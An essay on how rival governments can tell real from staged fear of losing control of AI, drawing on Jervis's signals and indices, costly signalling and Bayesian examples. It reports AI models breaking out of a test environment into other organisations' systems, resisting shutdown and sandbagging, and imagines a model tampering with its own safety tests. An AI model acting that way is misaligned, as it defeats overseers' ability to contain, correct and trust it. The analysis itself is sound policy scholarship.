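# Signals and indices: how to judge whether a government really fears losing control of AI

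## What governments say about losing control of AI

Loss of control of AI means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer stop or correct. The idea came from researchers, and governments have since taken it up. In July 2026 the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, warned of loss of control before an international audience in Shanghai. Two months later the US president, Donald Trump, signed an accord in which six companies promised, among other things, to watch their AI models for unintended behaviour. The two countries compete for the lead in AI, so each government has to decide how far to believe the other. Statements alone are weak evidence, because a government can voice a fear it does not have. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, such as these statements, from indices, which are harder to fake. For AI, indices might include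 the orders a government gives its own officials, the people it appoints, the computing power it sets aside for safety work and the delays it imposes on its own leading companies.

### Loss of control and its neighbours

Loss of control comes in degrees. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, uses a scale from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. Real incidents so far sit near the bottom of any such scale. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases, disclosed by the American developer Anthropic, in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The models could still be switched off, but they had done something their developer did not intend. A much more capable system that did the same and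 resisted correction would fit the full definition of loss of control.

Misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm and the system obeys, is a different danger from losing control of AI. But policy documents can use the phrase "loss of control" to describe misuse. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a Chinese policy document on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In that passage, its drafters were worried that terrorists might learn from AI how to build such weapons.

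A cyberattack involving AI can be either misuse or loss of control. It is misuse when hackers use a model to break into a network, and loss of control when a model breaks into a network that nobody told it to enter. The same precautions often protect against both, so a government that tightens security around its models may fear hackers, foreign spies or the models themselves.

In Chinese statements, the most important idea to distinguish from losing control of AI is losing political control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "controllability" (可控) has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot that tells a user something the censors forbid is outside the Communist Party's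 control, even though it is doing what the user asked. Chinese uses a different word, 失控, for loss of control in the sense used here.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numerical values set by its training. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. A national champion is a leading domestic company whose success the government treats as a national interest, such as OpenAI and Google in the United States or Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

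### What the Chinese government has said

Xi's first warning of 2026 came in January, but accounts of it differ. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Xi told officials from across the country that AI is as transformative as the steam engine and that China must not let it "spiral out of control". OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) dates what appears to be the same speech to 20 January, at the Central Party School, where the party trains senior officials. Arcesati places a January warning at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, and takes it to have concerned future technologies in general. The Politburo did hold a session on that subject on 30 January, but the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of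 the CCP Politburo* (2026), says Xi told officials to "guard against related risks" and does not mention loss of control. The Party School is therefore the likelier setting, though it is less clear whether Xi had only AI in mind.

The July statements are better documented. On 8 July Xi told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) treats as an escalation in tone. On 17 July Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that has an official full text. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) urges governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". It also calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control". Xi names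 both misuse and loss of control, though in the same sentence. Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when Xi described loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Specialists disagree about what Xi meant by it.

The warning takes up a few lines of Xi's speech. He also praised open-source AI, celebrated the founding of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars, and objected to governments that stretch "national security" too far in AI. That last remark fits Chinese complaints about American export controls. A reader in Washington could take the whole speech, including the line about loss of control, as an attempt to win friends and markets.

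The third Chinese statement is more technical. It comes from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer call TC260 the country's most influential standards committee on AI. Its AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding, but it guides the people who write technical standards and rules for particular industries. Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese officials to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than American officials would. Version 2.0, from September 2025, already dealt with loss of human control and recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. It covered nearly thirty risks in all, and Sheehan and Singer note that controlling politically sensitive content, rather than preventing catastrophe, had until then been the main motive for China's binding AI rules.

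Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a passage in which the drafters describe AI as improving itself at an accelerating rate and call for vigilance over whether its development "may exceed human anticipation and control". They list disobedience and deception among the risks that models pose. They also discuss industry reports of models that resisted being shut down, broke out of containment or "sandbagged" (deliberately did badly on tests). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit organisation that wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. It compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, and its choice of passages favours that view. Even so, the passages are difficult to read as coded talk about censorship or hackers, because a model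 that resists shutdown is a clear example of losing control of AI. They are direct evidence of what a committee of experts thinks, but not of how far the Politburo agrees.

### What the US government has said

The American counterpart is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX). "Super intelligence" in the title covers AI of every kind, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

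Mascellino describes four layers of control in the accord. In training and in use, companies should monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, meaning how closely the models' behaviour follows their developers' intentions. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor should check again, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive everyone's reports. The provision closest to loss of control is in the first layer, and under it companies should make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. It follows incidents at three signatories, including Anthropic. The provisions alongside it cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, which are mostly dangers of misuse.

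None of this has legal force. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Xi had visited the White House five days earlier, and the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described him as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs.

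The accord gained deadlines when administration officials met the six companies on 3 December, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies also "will aim" to have had an independent board committee review their compliance. Reuters mentions no penalty for missing a deadline. Still, the deadlines make the accord easier to check, because early in 2027 outsiders can ask each company who its auditor is.

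The two governments' statements are hard to compare because Xi names the danger without committing anyone to a specific step by a specific date, while Trump's accord commits named companies to dated steps but barely mentions the danger. The Chinese government professes more fear, in the sense that it says more about losing control of AI, but it may not believe what it says, so this doesn't show that it is the more frightened of the two.

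### What Trump and Xi agreed in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and accounts of the meeting describe different agreements. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence, but he didn't define it. Given the administration's new vocabulary, the word could mean systems far beyond human ability or simply AI.

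The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, telling CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

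Neither version clearly refers to losing control of AI. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions limits what commanders hand over to machines, and a government might want it simply because it fears a targeting error or an accidental war. "Guardrails" could mean almost anything. Shortly before the meeting, the US government had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to BigGo Finance.

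### Why it matters whether the fear is real

Suppose two governments agree to slow the development of their most capable models, each because it believes the other is afraid of losing control of AI. If both fears are real, the agreement partly enforces itself, because a government that expects a runaway system to harm its own country has little to gain from building one in secret. If one government is pretending, it has a strong incentive to continue secretly while its rival waits. The honest government then falls behind in the race and is still exposed to the danger it was trying to avoid. A government that wrongly dismisses a rival's fear as pretence, on the other hand, may pass up an agreement that would have held and keep racing against an opponent that wanted to stop.

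A government might exaggerate its fear to persuade a rival to slow down, to win over countries that worry about AI, or to justify tighter control of companies at home. It might hide a real fear to avoid alarming investors, strengthening calls for regulation it does not want, or showing a rival how much it would give up for a deal.

Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, describes how this suspicion looks from Beijing and Washington. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that frontier models pose real risks. But Dong argues that American safety terms such as "frontier threshold" have also served as tools of industrial policy, shielding certain firms and giving export controls "a respectable name". The main example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic first opened only to selected institutions. Dong sees that access as following geopolitical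 camps more closely than safety records. A system of safety tests built around American companies' closed models therefore looks inseparable from those companies' interests when viewed from Beijing. Dong also concedes that Washington can take little reassurance from a Chinese pledge of openness and safety that no outsider can check, "however sincere it may be".

Instead of waiting for trust, Dong wants an AI equivalent of the seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections that Cold War arms control relied on. This would consist of tests that third parties can repeat, tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptographic methods that prove such facts to an outsider without revealing the model's weights. The argument does not depend on Dong's loyalties, although an American official might discount the essay because it criticises Washington far more than Beijing.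 Dong acknowledges that the tools are immature and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Dong would use tamper-evident records to verify what a model did, but those records can't show a rival whether the government that agreed to keep them fears losing control of AI. With good enough verification, that might hardly matter, because neither side would need to rely on the other's fear. The two governments don't yet have such a system, so each has to judge the other by what it can see the other do.

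## Jervis's distinction between signals and indices

Robert Jervis's first book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, is about how governments judge rivals by their conduct. Jervis (1940–2021), who spent much of his career at Columbia University, developed it from his doctoral thesis and published it in 1970, with a second edition in 1989. In H-Diplo's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler recall that he later called it "the signalling book" and described its driving idea as "why should we believe anything?"

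The "images" in the book's title are governments' beliefs about one another, such as beliefs about a rival's strength or aims. The book examines how a state can change these beliefs without making the large sacrifices needed to change its main policies. A government that pretended to fear losing control of AI would be trying to change other governments' beliefs in this way.

### Jervis's definitions

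Jervis defines a signal as a statement or act whose meaning depends on an understanding, spoken or unspoken, between sender and receiver. His examples include diplomatic notes, military manoeuvres, the breaking-off of diplomatic relations and the shape of a negotiating table. At the Paris talks on the Vietnam War, the delegations argued for weeks about the table's shape because they all took it to show whether the communist National Liberation Front counted as a party in its own right.

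Both sides know that the sender of a signal wants to influence what the receiver thinks, and that a liar can use the same words and gestures as an honest government. Jervis compares signals to promissory notes, which contain no proof that the issuer will honor them. Signals still have some value, because a government that breaks its word is less likely to be believed the next time.

An index is behaviour that an observer treats as inherent evidence of an actor's intentions or abilities. The observer believes that the behaviour is inseparable from them and that the actor cannot control it well enough to create a false impression. Jervis's examples are private messages that the observer overhears or intercepts, patterns of behaviour that unintentionally reveal something, and major actions with high costs.

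In the Zimmermann telegram of January 1917, the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, secretly offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the First World War. British codebreakers read the telegram and passed it to Washington. Sending it took Zimmermann almost no effort, yet President Woodrow Wilson learned more about German intentions from it than he could have from any public declaration, because Zimmermann had not written it for American eyes. Many Americans nevertheless thought it was a British forgery, and so did not treat it as an index of German intentions, until Zimmermann admitted in March that it was genuine.

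Both words and deeds can be signals or indices. A navy uses deeds to send a signal when it holds manoeuvres off a rival's coast. The Zimmermann telegram consisted of words, but it was an index to those who believed it was genuine.

### Goffman and Schelling

*Robert Jervis*, Snyder's (2000) profile of his Columbia colleague, says Jervis's book adapts the sociologist Erving Goffman's ideas about performance to the economist Thomas Schelling's concern with strategic bargaining.

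Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), which draws on fieldwork in a small farming community in Shetland, separates the expressions that people give, chiefly in words, from those they "give off", such as tone, posture or haste. A farmer's wife who served local dishes to a visitor from the mainland would listen politely to the compliments while watching how quickly the visitor ate. She trusted the speed of eating more than the compliments because she assumed that the visitor was paying less attention to it.

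*Many Ways To Signal* reproduces a passage in which Goffman observes that someone may be calculating and hardly know it, or may express something deliberately but mainly because tradition calls for it. Governments do the same. A joint statement may mention AI safety because joint statements now usually do, and then the mention isn't evidence that the governments are afraid or pretending to be.

Schelling asked how a state could make a threat credible when carrying it out would hurt the state itself. One of his answers was commitment. A general who burns the bridges behind an army makes retreat so difficult that the enemy can expect a fight. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a game-theoretic study of crises, contrasts burning bridges with "burning money", in which a state gives something up to show how much it cares but leaves its later choices open. In AI, a government that dismantled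 its largest data centres would be less able to race, whatever it felt. If it instead spent a fortune on safety research, it could still race the next day, so a rival would have to decide what the spending revealed about the government's beliefs.

### How governments manipulate indices

Once an actor knows what observers are looking for, it can try to supply it. Goffman describes islanders who liked to watch, unseen from inside the house, as a neighbour coming to tea put on a warm smile at the door. They took the neighbour's earlier expression for the true one. Some neighbours realised this and began smiling a long way from the house.

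In general terms, the process runs as follows:

1. An observer believes that behaviour B reveals trait T.
2. The actor learns of this belief.
3. The actor produces B without having T.
4. The observer finds out, or comes to suspect it, and gives B less weight.

A Cold War example illustrates all four steps. At a Soviet air show in July 1955, American observers counted 28 of a new long-range bomber. An air force cannot fly aircraft it does not have, so the count (B) looked like good evidence of how many bombers Soviet factories were producing (T). According to the usual account, the Soviets had only 18 of the bombers at the show and flew ten of them past the stand twice. American analysts then predicted a fleet of hundreds. Photographs from U-2 spy planes later showed far fewer, and analysts trusted air-show counts less.

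The fourth step may come late or never, because a deceived observer has no reason to discount anything. When it does come, the discount need not be total. The biologist Peter Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, imagines a city in which 5% of all $20 bills are counterfeit and nobody can tell which. If everyone knows the proportion, a $20 bill will buy $19 worth of goods. People keep using the bills, and no one who accepts one at that price has really been fooled. An analyst who suspects that some governments stage a certain kind of behaviour can likewise keep using it as evidence but give it less weight. The discount is unfair to honest holders, who also get only $19, and to a government that really is afraid, whose behaviour will be discounted because other governments have faked the same behaviour.

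Actors can also exploit discounting. An actor that expects disbelief may let the truth show and count on the observer to dismiss it, as a poker player with a strong hand may act strong. Goffman called the result "a potentially infinite cycle of concealment, discovery, false revelation, and rediscovery". He thought the observer would usually keep the advantage, because people are better at detecting faked spontaneity than at producing it. This advantage is less certain when the actor is a government, because governments have professional deceivers and can rehearse. But a large deception needs many people to behave consistently for a long time, and any of them may talk.

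The U-2 photographs changed the American belief that a flypast revealed the size of the Soviet bomber fleet, though the fleet itself had not changed. "Index" therefore describes an observer's belief that a behaviour is linked to a trait, not a permanent property of an act. The same act can be an index for one observer and a signal for another who is better informed. This is also why intelligence agencies hide what they look at as well as what they have found, since a government that knows which behaviour is being watched could fake it. People in Beijing will read any article published in Washington that lists the signs of real fear in their government.

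Observers have less need to hide which behaviour they are watching for when displaying it without the underlying trait would harm an actor more than the deception could help. The actor may then know exactly what they are looking for and still be unable to profit from faking it. Economists and game theorists developed this part of Jervis's theory furthest.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Snyder credits Jervis with originating the distinction between signals and indices, "phenomena now commonly referred to as 'cheap talk' and 'costly signals.'" Cheap talk is communication that the sender loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. A costly signal is an act meant to persuade, with consequences for the sender that should deter anyone who does not mean it. Snyder's translation is convenient and partly right, but the two pairs of terms differ in a way that matters for judging governments.

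| Behaviour | Cost to the actor | Meant for the observer? | Jervis's term | Game theorists' term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech at a summit | Almost none | Yes | Signal | Cheap talk |
| Naval exercise near a rival's coast | Moderate | Yes | Signal | Costly signal, if a bluffer would not pay for it |
| General mobilisation of troops | Very high | Partly | Index, if the observer thinks a bluffer would not pay for it | Costly signal |
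| Private order that a rival intercepts | Almost none | No | Index | None, because the actor was not signalling |

The translation works for the speech and the mobilisation. It fails for the intercepted order, which is easy to issue but may be the most revealing item in the table. A costly signal is deliberate by definition, but an actor may never have intended anyone to see an index. Snyder's fuller description allows for this. It describes indices as "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake", so an index need not be costly.

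If an act is persuasive because the actor gave something up, an analyst needs to know what that was and whether an actor who was only pretending would have given it up too. If the act is persuasive because the actor was off guard, the size of the sacrifice doesn't matter, and the analyst needs to know whether the actor expected an audience.

"Signal" and "index" have different meanings in economics than in Jervis's work, so readers have to check which meaning an author intends. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers judge applicants whose ability they cannot see. He answered that education can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that abler people find it easier to acquire. Spence took the two words from Jervis and thought his own usage close enough to justify borrowing them. But he used "index" for attributes that a person cannot alter, such as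 age, and "signal" for those a person can alter, usually with some expense or effort. By that definition no order, appointment or budget could be an index, because a government can always choose otherwise, whereas in Jervis's usage any of them might be one.

Spence also explains why cost became so important in economic accounts of signaling. Most people apply for jobs too seldom to build a reputation for honesty, so the cost of education has to make their signals credible instead. Governments, by contrast, deal with one another for decades, and a lie today can spoil a negotiation five years later. Even costless statements between them can therefore carry some information.

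Statements can also be informative because making them can damage a government's relations with its friends. Robert Trager gives an example from 1876, when Tsar Alexander II wanted to know whether Germany would stay neutral if Russia went to war with Austria. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, replied that Germany needed Austria and would not let Russia destroy it. The reply was only words, but it disturbed the Tsar for days. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager cites a Russian diplomat who said that Russia abandoned the idea of war with Austria because of it. Trager argues that a government that disappoints a friend may drive that friend towards other allies, so it has reason not to do so lightly. A government risks much less by issuing a general warning about AI than Bismarck did with his reply, because the warning need not disappoint anyone in particular.

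Knowing that an act was expensive does not settle what it means, either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which applies signalling theory to powerful AI, uses the standard example of troop mobilisation. Calling up an army shows that a government is willing to spend heavily to get what it wants, but it also makes the government more likely to win if war comes. An observer can't easily tell how much of the expense was meant as a signal. The same difficulty would arise with a large budget for AI safety research if the research also produced better products.

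*Designing Signals for Deterrence* describes conditions in which a costly action can indicate less resolve than doing nothing. In its model, a state commits itself before a crisis, perhaps by law or through an automated system, to a rule for how it will show its resolve. The action then no longer has to be costly enough to deter imitators, so the state chooses the least costly one available. If the state was initially unlikely to be highly resolved, a costly action still indicates resolve. Otherwise, a state that does nothing can appear more resolute than one that takes the costly action. Governments often lack the ability to commit in advance, which this result requires, but it is still a reason not to rank evidence by cost alone.

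### Indices in biology

Biologists use "index" in a stricter sense than Jervis. Hurd defines indices as signals that physical constraint keeps honest. A large toad croaks more deeply than a small one because of the physics of sound, so rivals and mates can judge a toad's size from the depth of its croak. The link between croak and size exists whether or not any observer believes in it.

Hurd compares this kind of sign with two others. A handicap, like conspicuous consumption, is honest because it wastes resources, and it resembles the costly signal. A conventional signal, which is close to Jervis's signal, has a meaning that could be swapped with another's. In some other culture, for example, a raised thumb and a raised middle finger might have each other's meanings. Conventional signals can still be useful because of how others respond to them. An animal that bluffs with a threat display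 may meet an opponent that takes the threat seriously and fights, so bluffing can harm the animal even though the display itself does not.

Game theory has a counterpart to the toad's croak. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey by the economist Joel Sobel, describes games of "verifiable information", in which each type of player has a signal that no other type can send. If governments were playing such a game, one that feared losing control of AI could prove it by sending its type's signal.

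Some signs of a government's abilities come close to this. A country without a nuclear weapon cannot carry out a nuclear test, although it might imitate a small one with conventional explosives. A country that trains a frontier model and lets outsiders examine it has shown that it had the chips and engineers, or had access to someone else's. But governments have no equivalent of the toad's croak for fear of losing control of AI, because any government with the power to stop an AI project can do so without being afraid. A data centre's power use and waste heat may show that its machines are idle, but they can't show why.

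Signals and indices are hard to separate cleanly even in nature. Hurd notes that toads may already croak as deeply as they can sustain, in which case the burden of a deeper croak limits them as well as physics. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats fakeability as a continuum and discusses the gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator. The leap takes energy, but it relies mostly on speed and agility that the gazelle needs anyway to escape. Similarly, a ministry that already has inspectors in every large data centre can stage an inspection more cheaply than one that would have to recruit them.

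### Why observers read the same act differently

If an index exists in the mind of the observer, it depends heavily on what the observer already believes. In *Signaling and Perception*, Jervis (2002) returned to the subject of his first book with this in mind. To interpret an act, an observer needs some theory of how motives lead to behaviour, and observers with different theories will draw different conclusions from the same act, even an expensive one. When a state builds up its army, an observer who thinks that frightened states arm themselves will see fear, while one who thinks that ambitious states do so will expect an attack.

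In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis argued from psychology and history that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories and images they already have. The more ambiguous the information, the more influence those theories have. A delay to an AI model is highly ambiguous, because outsiders rarely know the reason for it. In his work on deterrence, Jervis also pointed out that statesmen tend to assume their own intentions are plain to others. A government that halts a project out of real fear may therefore not think to explain itself.

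Jonathan Mercer, a political scientist and former student of Jervis, turns these points against rational theories of signalling, which hold that costly acts separate sincere governments from pretenders. He objects that observers must first judge whether an act was costly and then what it reveals, and that these judgements depend on psychology. His *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) argues that people tend to attribute an adversary's unwelcome acts to its character and its welcome acts to circumstances. On this view, many American officials would put a Chinese decision to hold back a model down to a chip shortage, and Chinese officials might put an American delay down to lawsuits or a lack of electricity.

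A defender of the rational approach can reply that a theory of signalling may include the observer's prior beliefs, and that observers who keep misjudging others will suffer for their mistakes and learn. This is a fair reply for Spence's job market, where employers hire new people all the time, discover how productive they are and adjust their expectations. It is weaker for fear of losing control of AI, because governments have few past cases to learn from and no later event is certain to reveal whether a rival's fear was real. For example, an American official who wrongly attributed a Chinese delay to a chip shortage might never discover the mistake.

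Scholars still place Jervis in both traditions. *The Jervis Effect*, a collection edited by Immerman, Goddard and Labrosse (2026), has one chapter on his contributions to rational theories of state behaviour and another called "A Psychology of Rational Signaling". The two traditions are compatible enough for someone weighing evidence. The cost of an act limits who could have faked it, and the observer's theory determines what they think the act is evidence of. Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests affect which evidence officials notice at all.

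### A speech and an unpublished order

Suppose an American or Chinese head of government tells a summit that runaway AI threatens humanity. In the same month, one of that government's ministries sends a national champion a secret order to halt a training run (the long and expensive computation that sets a new model's weights) because the model has been tampering with its own safety tests. A rival's intelligence agency obtains a copy of the order.

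The speech is a signal. Everyone at the summit knows that the speaker wants to make an impression, and a leader with no fear of AI could give the same speech. The speech may commit the speaker a little, since journalists will quote it if the government later behaves recklessly. The rival's analysts should give it some weight, but not much.

Whether the order is an index depends first on whether the ministry expected outsiders to read it. If it did not, the order resembles the Zimmermann telegram, and the analysts can treat its wording as a guide to what officials believe. But the ministry may have already discovered that the rival was reading its mail. It could then have written the order for the rival to read and told the company by another route to ignore it. The same text would then be a signal disguised as an index. The analysts might detect the deception if the company's data centre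 kept drawing full power. A false order is also risky for the ministry, because an engineer who doesn't know it is false may obey it.

If the run really does stop, the halt is some evidence of real fear. Every idle week wastes expensive chips and lets competitors catch up, and a government that was only pretending would be less willing to accept those losses. But the company might have been about to abandon the run anyway because the model was performing badly. In that case little was lost by halting, and the ministry could present a technical failure as caution.

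Finally, the analysts' own theories affect how they interpret the evidence. An analyst who believes the government cares mainly about secrecy may accept that the order is genuine and the halt expensive, but still suspect that the real reason was a leak. The reference to tampering with safety tests is evidence against this, since a leak would call for tighter security and would not normally require an explanation about the model's behaviour. If the government later publishes the order to prove that its fear is real, the analysts will have to ask whether it had planned to publish all along.

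## How far an observation should change an observer's mind

An order that a government might have written for its rival to find is still evidence that the government fears losing control of AI, provided that governments without that fear would seldom write one. A sincere state is a government that has this fear, and a staging state is one that only pretends to. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the state is sincere, divided by its probability if the state is staging. If sincere states would do something four times as often as staging ones, the ratio is 4 and the observation favours sincerity. If both would do it equally often, the ratio is 1 and even a dramatic observation does not help to tell them apart.

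### When a measure separates the two

Suppose a government is considering a precaution, such as building a laboratory to test whether AI models can be shut down. Let *c* be the cost of the measure to the government. Let *v* be what the measure is worth to the government for its own sake, even if no foreigner ever hears of it. Let *g* be what the government gains if its rival takes the measure as proof of fear. The government acts when

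*v* + *g* > *c*

A sincere state values protection against runaway AI more than a staging state does, so its *v* is higher. The measure separates the two when only the sincere state finds it worthwhile:

*v*(sincere) + *g* > *c* > *v*(staging) + *g*

Suppose the laboratory is worth 6 to a state that sincerely fears losing control of AI and 1 to a state that is staging that fear, and that convincing the rival is worth 3 to either. The sincere state will then pay up to 9 and the staging state up to 4. If the laboratory costs 2, both will build it, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it built. If it costs 6, only the sincere state will build it. If it costs 12, neither will, so the rival should not infer anything from its absence.

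Game theorists call it a separating equilibrium when the two types behave differently and a pooling equilibrium when they behave alike. *Signaling Games* explains that separation usually depends on a "single-crossing condition", which means that whenever a less committed sender would be willing to send a stronger signal, a more committed one would be even more willing. Separation also tends to be wasteful, because honest senders have to spend more than an imitator would. A sincere government that would have been satisfied with a laboratory costing 2 must spend more than 4 to stand out.

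The gain *g* depends on how the rival reacts. If analysts in the rival capital stop treating laboratories as evidence, *g* falls to zero and pretenders stop building them. The governments that still build laboratories are then mostly those that want them for their own sake, so a laboratory becomes better evidence once the analysts have stopped counting it.

No government tells its rivals its *c*, *v* and *g*, so an analyst can only estimate them. The estimates give a rough idea of how often each kind of state would act, which is what the likelihood ratio requires.

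### Other motives

Specificity is the degree to which an indicator points to fear of losing control rather than to another motive, such as cybersecurity, censorship or secrecy. Other motives raise *v*(staging). Suppose a programme to lock down the weights of frontier models also protects them against thieves, and that this protection is worth 5 to any government. With the other figures unchanged, a staging state will now pay up to 9 and a sincere one up to 14. Both would therefore pay for a programme that costs 6, so adopting it no longer distinguishes them.

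A government might run a security programme only because it fears thieves, so the analyst should look for the part of the programme that this fear cannot explain. Fear of espionage could explain an order to stop outsiders from copying a model's weights, but it is much harder to explain in this way an order to stop the model from copying its own weights to another computer.

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) describes the same difficulty in ordinary diplomacy. China's push for control of the South China Sea could come from an interest in natural resources, regional military power, maritime commerce or national identity. Washington cares much more about some of these motives than others, and Beijing has reason to name whichever one worries Washington least. A government faking fear of AI has a similar incentive to attribute every security measure to the danger of losing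 control of it. Analysts should therefore give more weight to the details of a measure than to the reason officials give for it.

### Behaviour that the state expects to stay hidden

When a government expects no rival to see what it does, *g* is close to zero. A staging state then takes a measure only if it is worth doing for its own sake, and a measure aimed purely at loss of control almost never is. Having to spend even a little money or effort is therefore enough to deter it. For example, a staging state has no reason to have an official spend an afternoon writing instructions for what to do when a model resists shutdown, unless it expects the rival to read them. The Zimmermann telegram was informative for the same reason, since Germany did not expect its rivals to read it.

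But if officials think there is a 10% chance that the rival will intercept a planted document, and that convincing the rival would be worth 30, their expected gain is 3, the same as from building the laboratory in public. Planting a document that the rival will probably never find can therefore be worthwhile if convincing the rival is valuable enough. So a leaked document is weaker evidence when more depends on it, for instance in the weeks before two governments decide whether to slow down together.

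### Why a frightened state may race

A government gains little from its own restraint if its rival keeps racing. For example, a government might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% if both countries race, 9% if only one stops and 2% if both do. If it values avoiding the catastrophe at 100 and would lose 5 by falling behind, it will race rather than stop alone, because cutting the danger by one percentage point is worth only 1. If the rival had already stopped, joining it would cut the danger from 9% to 2%. That is worth 7, more than the lead the government would give up, so it would stop too.

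A state that really fears losing control of AI would stop racing if its rival did. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. A state that is only staging that fear would keep racing even after its rival had stopped. The two kinds of state therefore behave differently only once the rival has stopped, and a rival that doubts their sincerity will not stop first.

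Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that fierce rivalry leads both countries and companies to cut corners on safety. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, true or not. A mistaken belief that the other side will never stop is therefore enough to keep a frightened government racing. Brundage's earlier essay, *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, says more hopefully that it is "easier to play it safe when you know others are doing so". *Demonstrating Restraint* mentions that governments afraid of American AI might develop their own more recklessly to keep pace.

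Fear of losing control of AI can even lead a government to develop it faster. Officials who think their own engineers are more careful than the rival's may conclude that the safest course is to build advanced AI first.

A government's lack of restraint is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't fear losing control of AI. If 90% of sincere governments and 98% of those faking fear would race in such circumstances, an observer who gave a government a 30% chance of being sincere should lower that only to about 28% after seeing it race.

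A frightened government may still race, but this excuses it only from restraint that would make it lose ground to its rival. It does not excuse a failure to write emergency plans, to test whether the country's own models can be shut down, or to propose a slowdown that both sides could verify. These steps would barely slow a government down, so if it professes fear and neglects them, its rival has good reason to doubt that the fear is real.

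### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines a likelihood ratio with what an observer already believes. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. The observer multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst gives a rival government a 30% chance of sincerely fearing loss of control of AI, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. The head of that government then gives a speech about the danger. The analyst thinks 90% of sincere governments would make such a speech, but so would 70% of those pretending to be afraid. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these two percentages, about 1.3, raises the analyst's estimate to only 36%.

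The analyst's agency then obtains a secret directive that tells officials how to respond if a model escapes its developers' control. The analyst puts the chance of seeing such a document at 0.4 if the government is sincere, because many sincere governments would never write one and spies would miss some of those that exist. The analyst puts the chance at 0.05 if the government is staging its fear, so the likelihood ratio is 8.

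| Observation | Probability if sincere | Probability if staging | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the state is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 30% |
| Speech | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 36% |
| Speech, then secret directive | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 82% |
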